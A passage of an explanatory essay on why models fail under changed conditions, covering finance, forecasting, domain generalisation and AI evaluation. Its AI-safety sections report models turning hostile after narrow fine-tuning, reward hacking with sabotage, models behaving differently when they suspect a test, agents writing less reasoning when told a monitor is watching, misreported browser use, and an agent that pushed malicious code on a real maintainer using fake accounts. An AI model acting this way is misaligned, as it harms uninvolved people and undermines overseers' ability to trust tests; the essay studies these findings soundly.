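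The scaling laws may still hold, because they relate loss to computing power, while the chart relates it to dates. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against computing power. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. On this account, the condition that had stayed fixed was OpenAI's difficulty with larger training runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have established it.

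The earlier trend was also less steady than a straight line implies. The first line falls by about 0.07 over more than three years, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little further change until after GPT-5.2. He also warns that the scores may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the later models use 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden some progress before 2026, which would make the break look sharper than it was.

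Data from another company would help separate these explanations, since a problem specific to OpenAI should not cause a break elsewhere at the same time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Whatever the cause, a line fitted to OpenAI's scores up to 2025 would have been accurate when tested on the last few models before the break, but would then have badly underestimated the 2026 scores.

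### Models that held up

Some risk models kept working through shocks that made others fail. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet was responsible for its interest rate swaps, contracts with a total face value of $9 trillion. LCH had required Lehman to deposit money against possible losses, and had based the amount on a model of how far interest rates might move in the time it took to close out the contracts. Despite the turmoil in the markets, closing out the contracts used only about a third of the deposit, and no other member lost money. The model had to predict movements in interest rates over a few weeks, with a wide margin for error, but not whether Lehman would fail.

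Goldman Sachs avoided much of the early damage from mortgages, even though its GEO fund did badly. The New York Times (2009) reported that in December 2006 the firm's indicators, including value-at-risk, began to suggest that something was wrong. The mortgage business had lost money for ten days in a row, and although the amounts were small, the managers met and decided to reduce the firm's holdings. Their models had not forecast the crisis, but they were useful because the managers treated a run of small errors as a sign that conditions were changing and acted while they could still sell.

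### Why famous failures are weak evidence

People remember LTCM and Google Flu Trends because they failed, so such cases can't show how often models fail. Suppose a shock hits 200 models and ten break down. A book about those ten would describe nothing but breakdowns, even though only 5% of the models failed. It might also report that all ten were fitted to data from calm years, but that would explain little if the other 190 were fitted to the same years.

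Hindsight adds a second difficulty. Once house prices had fallen across the United States, it was easy to see that rising prices were the condition that mattered. An analyst in 2005 would have had to pick that condition out of many others that had also never changed. Some people did. In 2006 Taleb wrote that Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite", and two years later the government had to take it over. His warning shows that someone saw the danger but, like Sornette's successful warnings, it doesn't show how predictable the danger was.

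Forecasts recorded in advance avoid most of these problems, because nobody can leave out the successes or rewrite the failures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts of American deaths to the public COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 of the models in 2022. About two-thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline that carried the latest weekly figure forward, and a combination of the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Forecasts 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those one week ahead.

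## Can tests of AI systems share a blind spot with their training?

Anyone can eventually compare a forecast of deaths or share prices with the real figure. AI systems that take actions, such as playing a game, writing software or using the internet, are harder to check because developers have to judge from tests how the systems will behave in situations the tests may not include. If some condition held throughout training and testing, a system can pass every test and still behave badly once that condition changes.

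### A coin that never moved

The best-known demonstration is a small experiment with a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well programs perform on levels they were not trained on. Researchers can generate as many different levels as they like, but the coin is always at the far right.

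In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks by trial and error to play a video game, rewarding them only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the networks became good at reaching it. When the team then put the coin in random places, the networks still dodged the enemies and got to the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. A test on new levels from the same generator could not have shown whether the networks had learned to get the coin or to go to the right-hand end, because both required the same moves.

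This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. It differs from an ordinary failure of ability, where the character would get stuck or die. Langosco and colleagues think misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

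A simple score can hide the problem even after the coin has moved, because a character that ignores the coin will often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun, a network trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline player. The trained network may have done better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the networks went for the coin much more often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But some habits took more variety to remove. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, networks kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

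Testers also have to think of which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had left open whether the colour or the shape mattered, which makes this a case of underspecification.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.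 On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The educational version changed only the requests and kept the same flawed code in the answers. A held-out test for insecure code could therefore have given similar scores to a model trained on the original examples and one trained on the educational version, although only the first had become hostile on other subjects.

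Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when they contained the phrase, but almost never otherwise. Even with a broad set of questions, testers would have missed the problem if they hadn't included the phrase.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later showed that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports could produce the same effect without insecure code, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

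*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a result closer to the coin experiment. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. It learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. The safety training and the chat tests both used a conversation format.

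These results are strong evidence against relying on narrow tests, but weaker evidence against testing in general. Most of the hostile answers were easy to find once someone asked the right kind of question. The trigger phrase is harder to test for, because a tester would have had to know about it.

### When the fixed condition is the test

A task's resemblance to a test may trigger different behaviour in a model. Developers use artificial tasks in both training and evaluation. If those tasks have a recognisable style that real requests lack, the model could learn to behave well only when that style is present. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as nobody intended the coin to stand for the end of the level.

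Models can often recognise the style of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 examples from 61 datasets into test material and records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Those models are now more than a year old. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

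The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discussed the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A LessWrong post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. According to the post, Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness of tests affects how confident the company can be that the model is safe.

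Suppose a model never misbehaves in 10,000 test runs. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour in such runs is probably below 0.03%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 400 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper limit for those conditions is 0.75%, 25 times as high.

The 96% figure does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, or that the suspicion affected what it did. Models may also have this suspicion in real use, where some have stated that they were in a simulation. If a model suspects a test about as often in real use as in evaluation, and behaves well when it does, its good behaviour should largely carry over to real use. Developers therefore need to know how often models suspect a test in real use as well as in evaluation.

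### An attack on a real person

A model's suspicions about a test could bias the result in opposite directions. If the model thinks nothing around it is real, it may take actions that it would avoid if people could get hurt, so the test would exaggerate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may be more careful than usual, so the test would understate the danger.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about both. AISI was testing the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it.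 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with this model. AISI (2026) says these actions caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the people it targeted as simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident up to just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions.

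Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. After about four edits, when the researchers questioned it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is good evidence that the attack did not depend on the model believing it was in a simulation. If it had, evidence that the maintainer was real should have lowered the attack rate. The replay was itself a simulation, so the model may not have fully accepted the edits, but the original attack had a real target. The replay also shows a weakness in the common test of only asking a model whether an action is acceptable. Mythos 5 would often have given a reassuring answer about such an attack when it was about to carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its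 safety training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the training records to check.

The evidence about the other suspicion is less reassuring. The same researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, and in only 2% did it raise the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). Claude Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none, but the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often.

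Better training or better recognition of tests could explain this pattern. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out better test recognition. Suspicion does not always make a model careful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still attacked in 32%.

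### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Comparing different models cannot settle whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested improves its behaviour, because a newer model differs from an older one in many ways. Comparing runs of the same model is better but can also mislead. Suppose a model mentions that it might be in a test mostly when the scenario is far-fetched, and behaves well in those scenarios because the harmful choice is so obvious. Suspicion and good behaviour would then occur together even if neither affected the other.

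A stronger experiment keeps the task the same and varies the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as AISI did by changing what the model read. OpenAI did something similar with monitoring. According to 凤凰网, it found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. This shows that observation affected how much the agents wrote, but not that they broke more rules when unobserved.

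Researchers can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress that pattern and run the same task again. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes Anthropic's use of this method. The experiment needs a control because any interference with a network may make it behave worse. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 of 1,000 ordinary runs, in 3 of 1,000 when researchers suppress an unrelated pattern, and in 30 of 1,000 when they suppress the pattern linked to suspicion. Chance would be very unlikely to explain the increase to 30. If the suppression had worked and all three numbers were about the same, the suspicion would probably matter little for that task.

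According to a post by cheema, Anthropic's published figures for Mythos 5.2 leave this question open. In 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated audits, internal signs linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The 43% figure doesn't prove that the tests are unreliable because, as the post points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

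### Tests built from real use

Another approach is to remove the difference between tests and real use. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes one way to do this. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove details that could identify the users, delete the last reply, have a new model write its own, and check the new replies for misbehaviour. Because the prompts came from real users, they contain little to suggest a test. The researchers also found an unexpected kind of deception, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as if it had searched for it.

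Replaying a conversation is fairly easy, but replaying an agent's work is harder, because if a new model runs a different command from the old one, no record exists of what the computer would have returned. A program has to invent the result, and an inconsistency may show the model that it is being tested. In 2025 AISI built a tool for more realistic tests of this kind, which simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Test environments can still be difficult to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

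Past conversations also have the limits of any held-out sample. Even if a new model misbehaved in none of 100,000 replayed conversations, by the rule of three it could still fail up to 30,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. That upper bound applies only to the kinds of request that people made of the old model. People will give a more capable model tasks that they never gave its predecessor, and the old conversations will contain no examples of them.

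## Which changes to training and testing help?

No dataset covers every future condition, but developers can learn more from the data they have by changing how they split it and how they train on it. They can also keep checking the model once it is in use. Each of these changes assumes that new conditions will resemble old ones in some way.

### Splitting by group or by date

Suppose a developer has records of 2,000 patients, 100 from each of 20 clinics. At ten specialist clinics 90% of patients have a disease, and at the other ten 10% do. One rule identifies the clinic from the layout of the record and predicts disease or no disease, whichever is more common there. Another rule uses symptoms and is right for 80% of patients at any clinic.

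| Rule | Score on a random split | Score when whole clinics are held out |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the clinic | 90% | about 50% |
| Use the symptoms | 80% | 80% |

The random split favours the first rule, which is the right choice if the model will be used only at these 20 clinics. If it will be used at new ones, the developer should keep each clinic's patients together when splitting the data, as the team at Atrium did with each client's documents.

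Splitting the data by date can matter just as much. Suppose a quantity rises by one unit a day, and a rule predicts that each day's value will equal the value on the nearest day in the training data. If the developer holds out a random fifth of the days, the nearest training day is usually the day before or after, so the error is about 1. If the developer holds out the last 100 days, the error grows from 1 on the first of those days to 100 on the last, and averages about 50.

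In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out that shuffling data is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This discarded information about which features of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next.

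These splits can reveal a hidden mechanism only if it varied in the recorded data. Google's flu model could pass a test on later weeks because the mechanism hadn't varied there.

The precision of a test also depends on how many environments it includes, where an environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one clinic. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) treats each environment as a random draw from a larger population. On that assumption, a test on held-out environments gives an unbiased estimate of the average error in new ones, while a test on held-out cases from familiar environments is too optimistic. But each clinic counts as only one draw, however many patients it has. For a finished model tested at 20 new clinics, Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives a margin of 30 percentage points on the average error. The real uncertainty is smaller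 if the clinics have similar error rates.

A clinic also cares more about its own error than about the average across clinics. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how many clinics can have an error far above the average. If the average error is 10% and the standard deviation between clinics is 5 percentage points, at least 95% of clinics will have an error below about 32%. The inequality doesn't limit how large the error can be at the remaining 5%.

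### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

If the data come from several environments, a developer can also use the differences between them in training. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine training a program to tell cows from camels on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The program may learn to recognise the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, then the link between cows and grass varies while the shape of a cow stays the same, which is a reason to distrust the link.

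The simplest version of this idea, invariant prediction, searches for a set of inputs whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment. An example adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how this can help and what its drawback is. Suppose a worker's lung damage equals their dust exposure plus random variation with variance v, and a breathing test measures the damage with a random error of variance 1. At one factory v is 10, and at another it is 20.

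| | First factory (v = 10) | Second factory (v = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on exposure, if used alone | 1 | 1 |
| Best weight on the breathing test, if used with exposure | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Average squared error using exposure alone | 10 | 20 |
| Average squared error using both | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the rule that uses exposure alone is the same at both factories, so invariant prediction would choose it. That rule would keep working if a third factory had a faulty breathing machine. But when the machines work, its squared error is 11 to 21 times that of the two-input rule. If the third factory resembled the first except that its machine read c units too high, the two-input rule would have an average squared error of about 0.91 + 0.83c², so it would remain the better rule until c exceeded 3.3.

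Nobody can list the relevant inputs of a photograph in this way, because they are patterns of pixels. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, has a network learn features for which one final rule is the best possible in every environment at once. In its practical form, training minimises the sum over environments of

error + λ × (slope of the error as all predictions are scaled up)².

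If the network relies on grass, its predictions will be too confident in one environment and too cautious in another. Scaling them down would reduce the error in the first, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second, so neither slope is zero and the penalty is positive. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Invariant risk minimization needs many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the answer and others change with the environment. In the linear case, the method finds the right rule if there are more environments than changeable features, and otherwise relies partly on the changeable ones. Photographs with 1,000 changeable features would require at least 1,001 environments. In the non-linear case, they proved that a rule can look almost perfectly invariant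 in training and still behave like an ordinary model in a sufficiently different environment. If the changeable features' relation to the answer is reversed there, the rule's accuracy can fall almost to zero.

### Did invariance methods beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares ordinary training, which pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error, with eight methods designed to work in new environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and gave every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. No method's average accuracy beat that of ordinary training by more than one point.

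| Method | Average over seven datasets | Coloured digits, settings chosen on familiar environments | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL, the best on average | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

The coloured digits are an artificial task in which colour is a shortcut that changes between environments. Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage on this task when the researchers chose its settings using labelled cases from the new environment, but the advantage disappeared when they used familiar environments instead. The method can therefore find a better rule, but a developer without data from the new environment may be unable to recognise it.

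In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 67.0% when settings were chosen on held-out cases from familiar environments, and 63.8% when they were chosen on held-out environments. Most of this difference, which seems to contradict the advice to hold out whole groups, comes from the coloured digits. Without them, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Li and colleagues, using simpler models that they could tune more thoroughly, found that held-out environments were better for choosing settings. Even where holding out whole environments gives the fairest estimate of performance in new places, it may not be the best way to choose settings, especially when there are only three or four environments to hold out.

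Later comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects several of them, including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all the recent special methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They called the gains from special methods marginal and found that no method was consistently best.

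The gain seems more than "marginal" on one of the tasks, diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound. Networks trained on three operating conditions and tested on a fourth averaged 69.9% with ordinary training and 78.2% with the best special method. Networks trained on the fourth condition reached 99.9%, so data from the new condition helped far more than any change of method. The method that did best on video and sound from kitchens did worst on the motors, so a developer could not have chosen the best method for the motors from earlier results.

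Many very large models have trained on so much of the internet that a test's "new" environment may not be new to them, which may explain why they sometimes appear to handle new environments well. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the standard tests are no longer hard enough for such models, possibly for this reason. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that attributes much of this apparent success to contaminated training data.

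### Do causes travel better than other features?

Someone who knows the subject could limit a model's inputs to causes of the outcome. The argument is that a cause should still have its effect in a new place, while a correlation may not hold there. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes and deaths in hospital. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect.

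In all 16 tasks, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, in both familiar and new environments. Their accuracy also did not fall more than the restricted models' accuracy in the new environments. Using effects of the outcome as features alongside its causes also improved accuracy in new environments.

The lists of causes were sometimes very short. In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes. They also tried a longer list of features that were arguably causes (1,445 in those two tasks), which did better than the short list but no better than using every feature. They do not dispute the theory, and in their own simulations, causes gave the best predictions once conditions changed enough, as in the example of the breathing machine.

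Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposed causes were not stable. In the income data, place of birth and race were among the features whose relation to income changed most between environments, while for many features outside the causal lists it hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some features or lacked data on other causes that interfered. This explains the result well, but it also weakens the practical case for choosing causal features. If careful researchers cannot tell in advance which features will be stable, a list of causes gives less protection than it should in theory.

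Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they reversed the effect of every input except one. A model that used only the stable input then beat a model that used all of them. But in their equation the other inputs also help to produce the outcome, so they are causes too. The simulation therefore supports using stable relations, but does not show that causal relations are the stable ones.

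In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, in which a hidden mechanism affects both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the outcome equals an input X plus a hidden quantity U. In one region, X ranges from 1 to 3 and U is 10. In another, X ranges from 11 to 13 and U is −10. The outcome rises with X in each region, but a model fitted to the pooled data would predict that it falls. Adding a feature that varies with U, such as local prices, could correct this even though the feature doesn't affect the outcome. It would also help in a third region if it still varied with U there.

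Their slides, *When Shifts Happen*, report tests with the same three lists of features. For a popular method based on decision trees, accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with only the clear causes, 76.7% with the longer list and 77.0% with every feature. For three of the five methods, the longer list did slightly better than the full set. The evidence against very short lists is therefore stronger than the evidence for including every feature.

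Other results are similarly mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves that a model using only causes is the safest in the worst case, but its version with all variables performed better. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a hypothetical lung cancer study in which a model with causal constraints does worse on familiar data but better on new data.

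A few labelled cases from the new conditions can help a developer choose between such models. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the example of skin cancer, where one candidate model uses only the causes of the disease and another adds a symptom that may look different in the new population. For linear models, they prove that n labelled cases are enough to exploit the better of k candidates if the gap between their errors is larger than roughly ln(k)/n, given plenty of data from the old conditions and a limited change in the inputs. No method can do so reliably if the gap is much smaller. Simply picking the candidate with the best score may require a gap closer to 1/√n, which for 100 cases is on the order of 0.1 rather than 0.01.

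### Using disagreement between models

When several rules fit the data equally well, a developer can train more than one of them and see where they differ. Changing the random seed may not make the models different enough, so Teney and colleagues penalise two models when a small change to the input affects both of their outputs in the same direction. A second penalty stops the models from differing only on meaningless inputs, such as pictures with isolated pixels altered. It needs unlabelled examples, ideally ones that resemble the new conditions.

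Two models may not be enough. Teney and colleagues built an artificial task in which four separate features each predict the answer, and they note that methods limited to two models would do poorly on it. Even with one model per feature, someone has to choose among them, using labelled cases from new conditions or knowledge of the task.

Labelling only the inputs on which two models disagree can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to tell them apart. Suppose one model recognises birds and another recognises natural scenery, and they disagree on 200 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs. A random sample of 20 photographs would probably include none of those 200, so labelling it would not separate the models. If a person instead labels 20 of the 200, each label shows which model was right about that photograph.

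When the models disagree, the system can also withhold an answer and pass the case to a person. This is useful if people have time to review those cases and at least one model avoids the shortcut. Training models to use different features makes shared mistakes less likely, but the models still cannot learn about a cause that left no trace in the data.

### Stress tests and known shortcuts

If a developer suspects a particular shortcut, they can check for it with a stress test that changes only the suspected feature. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such tests for models that answer questions about pictures. For example, a model may say that it is raining when a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in sunshine. They collected 124 such misleading features. For each one, they generated pictures with and without the feature, and kept it only if it lowered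 the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 points or more.

None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 38% on the original 124 pictures, where guessing would have scored about 41%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had already got these pictures wrong, so the scores do not measure how often shortcuts mislead models in ordinary use.

Yang and colleagues then trained one small model further on pictures with some of the misleading features and tested it on the others. Its accuracy on the features left out of this training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. This is encouraging because most remedies deal only with shortcuts the developer already knows about. But there were only about 25 test features, and the model lost about 14 points on ordinary questions. It may have partly learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would help on misleading pictures but hurt on ordinary ones.

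Other methods correct a known shortcut by giving more weight to cases that break it. Kumar (*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, 2026) used Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Kumar blurred each training picture and recorded whether a trained network changed its answer. The answer changed for about 70% of the pictures with unusual backgrounds and at most 7% of the others, probably because the network had memorised the unusual ones individually. Retraining with more weight on the pictures whose answers changed raised accuracy on the worst group, water birds over land, from 57.3% to 80.8%. When the true groups were known, accuracy rose to 85.8%.

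That result comes from one dataset and one training run. It also depended on the 56 pictures of water birds over land in the training set, because without them there would have been nothing to find or reweight.

Scarce exceptions also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 980 of 1,000 validation pictures. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 98%, higher than a corrected model that is right 95% of the time on every kind of picture. The developer could look only at the 20 exceptions, but Hoeffding's margin for so few cases is 30 points.

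Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods when data was scarce and both the training and validation sets contained a strong shortcut. They warn that average accuracy on such validation data overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. They also found the validation data unreliable for choosing settings because it lacked exceptions to the shortcut. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of training pictures to the training set to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than those that only reweight groups.

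Many of the methods needed someone to label which pictures contained the shortcut. An automatic tool for finding these groups of pictures worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. Special methods did better in this study than in DomainBed, which makes sense because correcting an identified shortcut is easier than preparing for an unspecified change.

### Watching for change after release

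Once a model is in use, developers can also check whether conditions are changing. One way is to compare incoming cases with the training data, for example by training a second model to tell them apart. If the second model cannot, the inputs have probably not changed in any way it can detect. This check doesn't require the correct answers for the incoming cases, and it can start on the first day of use.

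Such a monitor can raise too many alarms or too few. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital from almost any X-ray, so a similar monitor would raise an alarm at every new hospital, whether or not the pneumonia model still worked there. A monitor that tests 200 inputs separately each day with a 1% false alarm rate will average two false alarms a day. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the swap of cats and dogs, would not set off the monitor.

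Checking predictions against the correct answers avoids this weakness but takes longer. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and staff check 100 cases a week and investigate whenever they find more than ten errors. They will have a false alarm about once every 20 months. If the error rate doubles to 10%, they have a 42% chance of noticing each week, so they will take about two and a half weeks on average to notice. A lender may wait months or years for the correct answers, because borrowers take that long to repay or default.

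Monitoring works best when early errors are small and someone can act on them, as Goldman Sachs did after ten days of minor losses on mortgages. It would not have helped the turkey, which was killed the first time its prediction was wrong.

### What theory allows

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on a model's error in new conditions, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite as the reasoning behind choosing models on familiar data. It applies to yes-or-no answers, and in one common form it reads

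new error ≤ old error + distance + λ.

A held-out test estimates the old error. Any two rules that the learner could have returned disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new ones. The distance is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ (unrelated to the penalty weight above), is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new conditions that any single rule can achieve.

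For example, if the old error is 2%, the distance 5% and λ 3%, the new error is at most 10%. A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled cases, at least for simple kinds of rule, but not λ, which depends on the right answers in the new conditions. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the new conditions, the distance is zero but λ is 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the new error.

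The distance can also make the bound useless for flexible models because of underspecification. If a network could learn two rules that agree on every photograph and disagree on every cartoon, the distance between photographs and cartoons is 100%. Kostin and colleagues note that such bounds can be uninformative when a change is large but orderly, such as when a machine always reads too high, even though the change would be easy to correct if its cause were known.

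Ben-David and other colleagues also proved in 2010 that neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough on its own, even if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Some such assumption is needed because two worlds could have identical training data and identical unlabelled cartoons, but opposite right answers for every cartoon. A learner would receive the same information in both worlds, so it would return the same rule. That rule's error rates on cartoons in the two worlds would add up to 100%, so in at least one world it would do no better than guessing. More photographs would not help, since both worlds contain the same ones, but one correctly labelled cartoon would tell the worlds apart.

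## How should one decide when the test cannot be trusted?

One labelled cartoon could be enough to distinguish those two worlds, but nobody can label an example of an event that has not happened. People still have to decide how high to build a levee or how much money to borrow. They can adjust a model's estimate to account for the chance that the model is wrong, or choose a plan that depends less on the estimate.

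### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

When experts calculate a very small risk, their figure assumes that their argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

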